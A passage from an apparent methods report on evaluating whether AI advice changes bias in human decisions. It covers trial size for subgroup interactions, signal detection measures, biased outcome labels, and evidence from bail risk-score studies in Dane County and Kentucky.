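A health service that can recruit only 100 or 200 doctors could drop the early starts and early stops. The remaining four schedules would still show all four effects in the last block, though not how they developed. This is a reasonable compromise if the service mainly wants to know what happens after long use.

### Why small trials miss differences between groups

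A trial large enough to show that an AI changes referrals may be far too small to show that it changes them differently for women and men. Statisticians call the average change a main effect, and the difference in change between two groups an interaction. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains how much larger the trial must be.

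Suppose a trial has *N* decisions, half with AI and half without, and half about women and half about men. Individual decisions have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 decisions each. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is √(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

The interaction is the change for women minus the change for men, so it involves four averages of *N*/4 decisions each. Its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*, twice that of the main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. The standard error shrinks with the square root of *N*, so restoring the ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many decisions.

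The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect. In Gelman's 2023 explanation of the rule, a treatment could have effects of 15 and 25 in two groups, which gives a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. If the effects are 10 and 30, the factor falls to 4, and if they are 0 and 40, the interaction needs no more data than the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* similarly bases its recommendations on whether an effect shrinks, disappears or reverses in the second group. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives sample sizes of 664, 2,656 and 10,624 for interactions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 standard deviations, so the required sample quadruples each time the interaction halves.

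A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. Interaction estimates that do reach statistical significance will exaggerate the true interaction more than threefold on average, because in such a small trial only estimates that are too large by chance can reach significance. A striking difference between women and men in a small study therefore justifies running a larger study but not changing policy.

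For the referral trial, σ is about 0.5, the usual value for a yes-or-no decision when both answers are about equally likely. The table gives the approximate trial size needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect if every doctor judges 40 cases.

| What the trial has to detect | Decisions | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-point change in the overall referral rate | 784 | 20 |
| A 5-point change in the gap between women and men | 12,544 | 314 |
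| A 2.5-point difference between trainees and experienced doctors in how much the gap changes | 200,704 | 5,018 |

The last row compares eight averages, which doubles the standard error again, and it assumes the difference is again half as large. This helps explain why there is so little evidence on whether skill protects people from a bias against a group, rather than from wrong advice in general.

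These figures treat every decision as independent. Decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike, so the trial would need more doctors to measure the overall change or compare levels of skill. This is less of a problem for measuring the gap between women and men, because every doctor sees both, so a doctor's general reluctance to refer cancels out.

Planting a strong bias also allows a smaller trial. Detecting the 14-point difference between the neutral AI and the one biased against women would take about 1,600 decisions, or 40 doctors. Finding that difference would show that doctors can absorb the AI's bias, but estimating how much they absorb from a typical product would require planting a bias of realistic size and running a much larger trial.

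### What a null result can mean

The null result in Goh and colleagues' trial is hard to interpret. Each of the 50 physicians answered four questions about the patient in the video and could change each answer after consulting GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the white man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. The two improvements were nearly equal, and the researchers conclude that the AI improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias.

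That describes the averages correctly, but the trial had only 25 physicians in each group and one clinical case. If the physicians' improvements had a standard deviation of one question out of four, which is a guess, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 14 percentage points. GPT-4's suggestions also did not change with the patient's race or sex when the researchers checked them, so the physicians had no AI bias to inherit. The trial tested only whether physicians would use the same advice differently depending on the patient's race or sex.

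A null result can also arise because people ignored the advice. Wang and Baiocchi point out that good advice may fail to help because of how a tool delivers it. Likewise, a biased AI that nobody consults will look harmless until a better design leads people to use it. Opposing effects can also cancel out, as when an AI helps women at first and harms them later, or when trainees copy a bias that experienced doctors overcorrect.

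The planted bias helps distinguish these cases. If doctors follow the strongly biased AI, they were reading the advice and the trial could detect a gap. Finding no gap with the neutral AI is then more informative. If even the strong bias has no effect, the researchers should first check whether the doctors looked at the advice.

The health service should also decide in advance how large a gap would matter. Suppose it chooses 5 points. An estimated change of 1 point with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 4 rules out a change that large. The same estimate with an interval from −13 to 15 leaves open much larger changes in either direction, although a report might describe both results as "no significant difference".

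### Simulated cases or real patients

About three-quarters of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review used laboratory tasks or written cases. Studies that deliberately plant a bias have to work this way, because it would be unethical to give doctors advice designed to keep real patients, such as sick women, from seeing a specialist. Written cases also have known answers, and researchers can change the patient's sex while keeping everything else the same. But the doctors know that no patient will suffer, and they take part for about an hour, not a year.

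In a clinic, researchers can still randomise when each doctor gets the real AI, and record the recommendations it withholds from the doctor. But they don't have matched patients, and often don't know the right answers. They also face practical problems that a simulation avoids. Randomising by patient may only require checking whether a record number is odd or even, but a schedule for each doctor requires software that tracks the doctor's place in it.

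Doctors in a clinic also affect each other. Those without the AI may pick up its patterns by talking to colleagues who use it. Doctors also share specialist appointments, so if the AI leads some of them to refer more men, other doctors' patients wait longer, even if those doctors don't use the AI. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole clinics when such effects are likely. This helps keep the effects from distorting the comparison but leaves fewer independent units, so 300 doctors in 15 clinics may provide little more information than 15 separate results.

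The health service could start with the simulation, which is cheap enough for comparing several ways of presenting the advice, and reject any unsafe ones before they reach patients. It could then introduce the version that passes to clinics in a random order. If there are too few staff to install it everywhere at once, the clinics would have to start at different times anyway.

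## Which measurements reveal a bias that accuracy hides?

Researchers usually measure how accurate people's decisions are in a trial, but decisions about two groups can be equally accurate and still involve very different mistakes. Accuracy also can't show whether a gap between groups came from the AI's advice or from how people followed it.

### Where a gap in selection comes from

Suppose an AI recommends some applicants for interview and a recruiter decides about all of them. For any group of applicants, the share selected is

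S = r·a + (1 − r)·o

Here *r* is the share of the group that the AI recommends, *a* is the share of those recommended whom the recruiter selects, and *o* is the share of those not recommended whom the recruiter selects anyway.

Suppose the AI recommends 60% of men and 40% of women, and the recruiter interviews 90% of the recommended applicants and 20% of the others, regardless of sex. Then 62% of men and 48% of women get an interview, so the AI's gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14. Whenever the recruiter's two interview rates are the same for men and women, the final gap is the AI's gap multiplied by the difference between those rates, which is 0.7 here.

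Now suppose the recruiter is harder on women, and selects 80% of those recommended and 10% of the others. Only 38% of women get an interview, and the gap grows to 24 points. Ten of those points come from treating men and women with the same recommendation differently, and the other 14 follow the AI's recommendations. (This split can depend on which group's *a* and *o* serve as the standard. Here it doesn't, because both fall by the same amount.)

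| | Men | Women, if followed evenly | Women, if followed unevenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the AI | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Selected if recommended | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Selected if not recommended | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Selected overall | 62% | 48% | 38% |
| Decisions that agree with the AI | 86% | 84% | 86% |

The last row shows the overall agreement rate, r·a + (1 − r)(1 − o), which many studies report as their measure of reliance. When the recruiter treats men and women unequally, this rate is identical for both, because the recruiter accepts fewer of the AI's recommendations of women but more of its rejections of them, and the two differences cancel out. The rate differs slightly between men and women when the recruiter treats them alike.

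Similarly, in Green and Chen's first experiment with risk scores, participants matched the score in 40.8% of their predictions for both Black and white defendants, but their average prediction was 2.4 points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants. A later paper, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), again found a racial difference in how strongly the score influenced people in one version of its experiment, but no racial difference in how they deviated from the score. Researchers who measure both influence and deviation should therefore say beforehand which one they will use to judge bias.

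The formula measures a gap but does not show its cause, because people would make some of the recommended choices without the advice. Suppose a recruiter who never sees the recommendations selects 70% of the applicants the AI would have recommended and 30% of the others. The gap is 8 points without any advice. Showing the advice to a recruiter who follows it evenly raises the gap to 14 points, so the advice accounts for only 6 of them. This calculation requires data on the recommendations withheld from recruiters as well as those shown to them.

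Unequal values of *a* can also be justified. If the AI sets a higher bar for women, the women it recommends will be stronger on average, and a careful recruiter would select more of them. Matched files remove this difference in strength.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* made a comparison of this kind with real decisions. In a Pennsylvania county, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores reports about children's welfare, and staff decide which families to investigate. Among the children the tool most strongly flagged for investigation, the share investigated rose after the tool was introduced for both Black and white children, and rose slightly more for white children. This gives no sign that staff took the tool's strongest warnings more seriously when the family was Black.

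### Two kinds of error with the same accuracy

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were right. Signal detection theory takes this into account, and separates a person's skill from their readiness to say yes. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener could hear a tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the theory also applies to medical diagnosis, personnel selection and jury verdicts.

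Take an investigator who decides whether insurance claims are fraudulent. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of fraudulent claims that the investigator calls fraudulent. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of honest claims that the investigator calls fraudulent. *Z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. The two measures are

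sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

The theory assumes each claim gives the investigator an impression of guilt, which can be weak or strong. The impressions from honest claims form one bell curve, and those from fraudulent claims form another of the same width but with a stronger average. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The investigator says "fraud" when the impression is stronger than some cut-off, and the criterion is how far that cut-off lies above the midpoint between the curves. A negative criterion means the investigator accuses people on weaker evidence, and a positive one means the investigator requires stronger evidence.

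Suppose the investigator has a sensitivity of 2 for customers from each of two neighbourhoods, but a criterion of −0.5 for one neighbourhood and +0.5 for the other.

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fraudulent claims caught | 93% | 69% |
| Honest customers accused | 31% | 7% |
| Accuracy if half of the claims are fraudulent | 81% | 81% |
| Accuracy if a tenth of the claims are fraudulent | 72% | 91% |

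An honest customer in neighbourhood A is more than four times as likely to be accused as one in the other neighbourhood, yet accuracy is 81% in both when true and false cases are equally common. Researchers often build test sets with this even split, which hides this kind of difference.

With the more realistic mixture in the last row, accuracy is lower for neighbourhood A because the investigator applies a different standard there. The investigator can spot fraud equally well in both places, but a manager who looked only at accuracy might order more training in spotting fraud instead of asking the investigator to apply the same standard. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a similar example from memory research, where one person scores 84% and another 74% on a test of which faces they have seen before. Both have a sensitivity of about 2, but the second person is much readier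 to say "yes".

A criterion away from zero is sometimes justified. When fraud is rare, an investigator who wants to be right as often as possible should lean towards "honest". A doctor may reasonably order a scan on slight evidence if missing a cancer would be far worse than an unnecessary scan. If fraud really is more common in neighbourhood A, a lower criterion there could raise overall accuracy, though that alone would not make it fair.

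Sensitivity and criterion are harder to measure with few cases. *Z* has no value at 0% or 100%, so neither measure can be calculated for someone with no false alarms. The usual correction, which Wixted describes, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/*N* and a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/*N*, where *N* is the number of cases of that type. This can create a false difference between groups of unequal size. An investigator who accuses none of 50 honest majority customers and none of five honest minority customers gets corrected false-alarm rates of 1% and 10%. With equal hit rates, that difference alone lowers the criterion for the minority by about 0.5 and sensitivity by about 1. Using equal numbers of cases from each group avoids this.

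The assumption that the curves are equally wide may also be wrong. If the files on one group contain less information, impressions of its members may vary more, and then d′ changes with the criterion and no longer measures skill alone. Evaluators can test this assumption with graded answers, such as a rating from 1 for "certainly honest" to 6 for "certainly fraudulent", but Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers are not enough. Anyone calculating the criterion should check its sign, because the formula printed in Wixted's article omits the minus and so swaps lenient and strict.

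### Recommendations that lower the bar

Benk and Miller used these measures in a web experiment on ways of presenting an AI's help. Participants recruited in Britain saw sets of 16 words, some included to mislead, and judged whether a given theme was present. Everyone did ten trials with feedback and then ten without. The help came from stored GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had calibrated to be right 70% of the time.

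One group worked alone. Three groups got a recommendation, either by itself or with additions. The fifth group had a hypothesis-driven display, which let people explore the evidence and its uncertainties but gave no recommendation.

| Help that participants got | Criterion compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
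| Tools for exploring, no recommendation | −0.09 (within chance) |

All three kinds of recommendation reliably lowered the criterion, but neither sensitivity nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Letting people explore alternatives did not prevent this shift while the recommendation was on the screen. People took 48.5 seconds per decision with the hypothesis-driven display, compared with 28.9 seconds with the plain recommendation.

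Recommendations moved people closer to neutral, so Benk and Miller's term for the shift, "hidden bias", needs some qualification. The estimated baseline criterion was +1.16, a strong lean towards "no". If people's sensitivity was 1, a fall in the criterion to 0.82, as with the explained recommendations, would raise false alarms from 5% to 9% and hits from 25% to 37%. This would hurt people who are falsely accused but help those trying to catch the guilty. If half the themes were present, accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%, an improvement that a study with about 58 people per group could miss.

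The shift may also have come from this AI's particular answers. If it answered "present" about as often as "absent", anyone who followed it would have ended up less strict about answering "present" than people working alone. Repeating the experiment with an AI that answers "present" less often would show whether recommendations make people less strict in general or pull them towards the AI's own level of strictness. The hypothesis-driven display differed from the plain recommendation by only 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.06 on each figure, so the two could easily be equally good. Its advantage over the explained recommendation is clearer.

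The paper concludes that experts are as susceptible as novices because participants' knowledge of the task predicted their sensitivity but not their criterion. To show that knowledge gives no protection, the researchers would have to compare how much the recommendations influenced more and less knowledgeable participants. The experts were also lay people who knew more about the task, so the finding is weak evidence about radiologists or judges. The experiment could not test for unequal treatment, because no one in it judged people. A study that did would have to calculate the criterion separately for each group being judged and check whether the AI moved it further for one of them.

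### Telling good advice from bad

Researchers can also apply signal detection to the advice itself. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice, sensitivity is the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice, and a negative criterion is a general readiness to accept what the AI recommends. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) similarly treat catching inaccurate or unfair outputs as a signal detection task.

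The paper's model gives the accuracy of a person with an AI as

p·q + p(1 − q)(1 − f) + (1 − p)q·h

where *p* is the person's accuracy alone, *q* is the AI's, *h* is the share of correct advice the person accepts when they would have been wrong, and *f* is the share of wrong advice they accept when they would have been right. Take two doctors who are right 70% of the time alone and use an AI that is right 80% of the time. One accepts 60% of the useful advice and 30% of the harmful advice. The other accepts 90% and 81%. Both end up at 80% accuracy, but the second doctor can hardly tell good advice from bad and would suffer much more if the AI got worse, or if it was already worse for one group of patients.

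*Beyond AI advice* points out that readily accepting advice is sensible when the AI is more accurate than the person it advises. An evaluator should therefore worry less about a high acceptance rate than about one that stays the same whether the advice is right or wrong.

Measuring *h* and *f* requires the user's own first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* adds that reliance cannot be inferred when that answer already matches the advice. If a doctor and a biased AI both underestimate a woman's risk, the calculation excludes that case. This measure is therefore least able to detect biases that the user and the AI share, and researchers have to look for those in the final decisions.

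### Confidence and "I don't know"

People who are unsure about a case can often ask for another opinion or more information. If AI support makes them stop asking, they will decide cases they would previously have put off, and a score that counts only correct answers can miss this change.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked questions that their AI almost always got wrong. Access to the AI cut the share of questions people declined from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second.

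The other three experiments also varied whether people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer. People had to ask for the AI's answer except in the last experiment, where it appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
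| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid version of experiment 3, wrong answers rose from 40% of all questions to 87%. The share of correct answers also fell, so some of the additional wrong answers must have replaced answers people would have got right, not just an "I don't know". Payment made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

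In the unpaid version of experiment 2, people were more confident with AI than without it (an average of 76 out of 100, compared with 30) but got fewer questions right (10%, compared with 28%).

Accuracy fell in these experiments, but with a somewhat better AI it could have risen even as people gave many more wrong answers. In experiment 3, people without AI got 28% of the questions right and 40% wrong, and declined the rest. If people using AI had declined 2% and got 30% right, accuracy would have been slightly higher, but they would have got 68% wrong. In medicine or policing, that would mean many more mistaken actions in cases where people would otherwise have held back.

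Sensible delegation could explain the result, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot because the advice was usually wrong. The participants did not know it was wrong, and with equal gains and losses, the expected gain from answering is positive whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Someone who had usually found AI right about facts would therefore have had good reason to answer every question. The experiments establish that giving people an answer nearly eliminates "I don't know" responses, even when the answer is bad, but it remains unknown whether people would also stop declining to answer in a field where they know the AI is unreliable.

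Asking for confidence ratings may encourage people to guess instead of declining to answer. The researchers suspect this is why people without AI declined only 17% of the unpaid questions in experiment 2, the only one that asked for ratings, compared with about a third in experiments 3 and 4. A study also needs a rule for what counts as declining. This one counted blanks and random typing as declining, but treated "green?" as an answer.

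None of the questions concerned a social group, though the measure could easily reveal unequal treatment. Suppose recruiters working alone set aside 10% of men's files and 30% of women's for a second look, because more of the women have unusual careers, and an AI score brings both figures down to 2%. Men and women now get second looks at the same rate, but the rate has fallen by 28 percentage points for women and 8 for men.

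### What each measure needs

| Measure, calculated for each group | Record of the AI's advice | Correct answers | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | No | No | – |
| Share selected with and against the AI's advice | Yes | No | Advice withheld from unaided users, to show cause |
| Sensitivity and criterion for the cases | No | Yes | Enough true and false cases in each group |
| Acceptance of good and bad advice | Yes | Yes | The user's first answer |
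| Confidence | No | Only to test whether it is justified | A rating for each decision |
| Share declined or put off | No | No | A real option to decline |

A study can collect nearly all of this data from the same set of decisions. Asking people for their first answer is the only step that may change how they use the AI.

### When the correct answers are biased

Every "yes" in the column for correct answers assumes that those answers are correct for both groups. In criminal justice, they often are not. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) points out that risk scores are meant to predict reoffending, but developers train and test them on rearrest. The chance that police learn of a crime can vary with the offender's race, sex and age, partly because of where officers patrol and what witnesses report.

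Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend (the figures are invented). The police catch 30 of the 40 in the first group and 20 of the 40 in the second. Two judges predict who will reoffend, and researchers check their predictions against the arrest records.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who identifies all 40 reoffenders: apparent false alarms | 10 of 70 (14%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
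| Judge who identifies only those later arrested: apparent false alarms | 0 of 70 | 0 of 80 |
| Judge who identifies only those later arrested: real reoffenders missed | 10 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The first judge is perfect and treats both groups alike, but appears biased against the second group. The other judge labels 50% more people in the first group than in the second, although both groups reoffend equally, and gets a perfect score. Accuracy, sensitivity, criterion and the measures of good and bad advice all fail in this way. If developers trained the AI on the same records, a judge who copies it will appear more accurate than one who corrects its bias.

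The selection rates and the rates of following each recommendation would still be correct, because calculating them doesn't require outcomes. They would show that the second judge labelled 30% of one group and 20% of the other, but not whether that gap was justified.

The Allegheny tool shows how unreliable accuracy can be as a measure when it is uncertain which decisions were correct. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) counted a decision to investigate as correct if the authorities removed the child from home within two years or received another report within two months. The decision itself can affect both events. On this measure, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and the staff who used it were right for 46.5%.

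The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculation in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The order reversed, with 48.4% for the tool alone and 50.4% for the staff. The researchers no longer believe the data show which was more accurate. They also found that the staff and the tool were trying to predict different things, so scoring the staff on the tool's targets was unfair from the start.

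Correcting the data changed the comparison of selection rates much less. In the corrected data, relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. The staff who used the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The first analysis had put the two gaps at 20 and 9 points.

Researchers who must rely on doubtful records can test how much their conclusions depend on those records being accurate. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* combined recorded arrests with simulated unrecorded crime and checked how sensitive its results were to the assumptions. An evaluator using a hospital's diagnoses or a company's performance ratings could likewise ask how many cases the records would have to miss in one group before the conclusion changed. If a few would be enough, the evaluator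 should not use those records to decide whether the people or the AI were biased.

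## What can real decisions show once an AI is in use?

Records of real decisions are often incomplete as well as inaccurate. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them beforehand. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. Similarly, employers never see how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, and banks never see whether a refused borrower would have repaid the loan.

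### When the visible cases look fair

Suppose a judge decides whether to detain 100 defendants from each of two groups. The figures are invented.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Released and returned to court | 54 | 54 |
| Released and missed court | 6 | 6 |
| Detained, but would have returned | 10 | 30 |
| Detained, and would have missed court | 30 | 10 |

The court's records show only that the judge detained 40 people from each group and that 10% of those released from each group missed court. On this evidence, the judge appears to treat the groups alike.

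The full table shows that 16 people in the second group would have missed court, compared with 36 in the first, yet the judge detained the same number from each group. Among defendants who would have returned, the judge needlessly detained 10 of 64 in the first group (16%) and 30 of 84 in the second (36%).

Anywhere from none to all of the 40 detained people in a group might have returned, so the share needlessly detained could be anything from 0% to 43%. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, mention studies that address this problem by comparing judges who release different shares of defendants. If cases reach judges more or less at random, the behaviour of the extra people released by lenient judges shows how some of those detained by strict judges would have behaved. Another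 approach is to randomise whether the judge sees the AI's advice.

### A court trial of a risk score

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge can release the person on a signed promise to return or demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment is a risk score based on age and criminal record, but not race or sex, and it comes with a recommendation for signature release or cash bail. In a trial that began in 2017, court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either half of the trial.

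*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. The judge released 705 of the 943 people on a signature when the score was not provided, and 705 of the 948 when it was. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows who got cash bail.

| Share given cash bail | Without the score | With the score |
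|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| All men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| All women | 20.9% | 16.2% |

Among men, the racial gap narrowed from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3, a change that was not statistically significant. Imai and colleagues also found no statistically significant effect on the gap when they compared men who posed a similar risk. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap among all men runs from a narrowing of 10 points to a widening of 8, so the trial could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter.

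The researchers left women out of the racial comparison because there were too few. Cash bail for non-white women fell from 17 of 81 cases to 6 of 73, which could be a real benefit or chance in a small subgroup.

The gap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 12 points. Imai and colleagues' analysis also suggests that the score widened this gap, most clearly among people at risk of committing a violent crime. However, their analysis assumes that the data include everything relevant the judge knew. The data left out what lawyers sometimes told the judge about an arrestee's job and family. When the researchers allowed for such missing information, their estimates for women became much less certain.

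### The judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the same data to test whether the score made the judge more accurate. They counted a signature release as a mistake if the person then missed court or committed a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have done neither after a signature release. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake, but the randomisation let them estimate how much the score changed how often it happened.

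Imai and colleagues' counts of new crimes show how this works. The share of all arrestees who got a signature release and committed no new crime was 52.4% without the score and 53.1% with it. Because the trial was randomised, both halves should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime after a signature release. If 0.7 percentage points more of the arrestees were released this way and committed no new crime, then 0.7 points fewer got needless cash bail. This estimates the difference between the halves, although nobody knows how many needless bail decisions there were in either.

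Mistakes that the court could see also fell, from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%. Total mistakes therefore fell by about 1.7 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of more than 5. After adjusting for differences between cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The judge seems to have used the score. Decisions matched its recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The score therefore changed some decisions without detectably improving them.

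The trial included no decisions made by the score alone. If the score recommended a signature release but the judge demanded cash bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved after a signature release. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results that the score alone could have produced. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%. Even allowing for the missing outcomes, following the score alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions did.

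This pattern was strongest for non-white arrestees. For them, the score alone would have produced significantly more mistakes than the judge alone in predicting new crimes and new violent crimes. For white arrestees, some of the results were unclear. These results are a good reason not to base decisions on the score alone, but a significant result for one group and an unclear result for another do not establish that the score would treat the groups differently.

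Whether the judge or the score is better also depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge only if a needless bail decision is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime, the data favour the judge even if a needless bail decision is only about a third as bad as a violent crime. Someone who cares much more about preventing crime than about avoiding needless bail might reasonably find the comparison inconclusive.

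These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final findings. The same judge also decided cases with and without the score. Wang and Baiocchi point out that neither analysis accounts for repeated exposure, so anything the judge learned from the score could have affected decisions in the cases without it.

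### Kentucky's lenient recommendations

Kentucky judges already had a risk level of low, moderate or high for each defendant when a new law took effect in June 2011. The law added a recommendation against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It added no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so they could serve as a comparison group. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%.

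The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. One possible reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation gets less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

A 2024 version of the paper compared Black and white defendants. Before the change, judges were lenient about equally often with both groups. The change raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The difference of about 8 points was statistically significant, though its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 15 points.

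Most of this apparent selective adherence came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, regardless of the defendant's race. When Albright accounted for each judge's overall response to the new law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

An invented example shows how this can happen. In one county, 50 of 1,000 defendants are Black, and the judge is lenient with 60% of defendants of each race. In another, 400 of 1,000 are Black, and the judge is lenient with 30% of each race. Across both counties, 33% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants get a lenient decision, although each judge is equally lenient with both races.

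The statewide gap still matters to the defendants. In this example, it would disappear if the two judges followed the recommendation equally often, but not if judges were trained to treat Black and white defendants alike. An audit therefore has to compare decisions both within each decision-maker's cases and between decision-makers.

The Kentucky evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Albright had only about three months of data from before the change, and something else could have affected lower-risk defendants at the same time. Albright also compared judges' decisions rather than their mistakes, which avoids the problem of missing outcomes but can't show whether judges were lenient with the right people.

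More lenient bail decisions may not have kept many people out of jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many low-risk people were jailed. An audit that checked only the type of bail would have missed this.

### What an organisation should record

Kentucky's records do not show what information judges discussed when they set bail, so Albright had to estimate how often they had considered the risk level before 2011. An organisation can avoid having to make such estimates by keeping a log from the day it introduces an AI.

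| What to record for each case | What it allows an auditor to check |
|---|---|
| The AI's advice and the version of the program | How large the AI's own gap between groups is |
| Whether and when the person saw the advice | Whether the advice could have influenced the decision |
| The person's first judgement, made before seeing the advice | Which decisions changed after the advice |
| The final decision | How large the gap is in the decisions people actually get |
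| The outcome, or a note that it is missing | Which decisions were mistakes, and for whom nobody can tell |

The log should also identify the decision-maker and, where the law allows, the group to which the person being judged belongs.

Suppose recruiters reject 100 men and 100 women, then learn that the AI recommends interviewing all of them. They change their minds about 40 of the men and 20 of the women. An auditor who has both the first and final decisions can see that the recruiters followed the AI's advice twice as often for men. With only the final decisions, the auditor could not tell whether the recruiters had preferred men from the start or were more willing to follow the AI's advice about men. Even with both sets of decisions, the auditor would have to check whether the men had stronger applications.

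Asking people for a first judgement may change how they use the AI. An organisation could test this by asking for one in a random sample of cases, then checking whether the final decisions in that sample differ from the rest.

Logs can't show what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way, such as how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. To find out, an employer could interview a few applicants chosen at random from those it would otherwise reject, and hire those who do well. If many of the people hired this way turn out to be good at the job, and most of those are women, the usual process is probably missing good women. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random, so it has to rely more on comparisons like those in Dane County.

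### Running the AI silently

An organisation can also store the AI's advice without showing it to anyone. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment, and the Dane County trial used it for odd-numbered cases. The researchers therefore knew the score-based recommendation in those cases, even though it could not have influenced the judge.

Before an AI goes into use, silent running shows how its advice compares with staff decisions. Suppose a bank runs a lending program silently for three months. The program would approve 70% of men and 55% of women, while staff approve 66% and 60%, so the gap is 15 points for the program and 6 for staff. The bank can investigate before the program affects any customer, starting with the women whom staff approved and the program would have refused.

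The test does not show what staff would do with the advice. The bank also does not learn whether the customers it refused would have repaid, even those the program would have approved.

Once the AI is in use, the bank can keep hiding its advice from a randomly chosen group of staff. Their decisions show what would have happened without the advice over the same period. Hiding all advice from some staff is better than hiding it from everyone in some of their cases, because people can apply what they learn from the AI to cases where they don't see its advice. In a hospital, hiding the AI's warnings becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that they help patients.

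### Audits of tools and audits of decisions

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes the largest recent audit of hiring software. The audit examined the recommendations one company's software made on 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 150 employers. The software had labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

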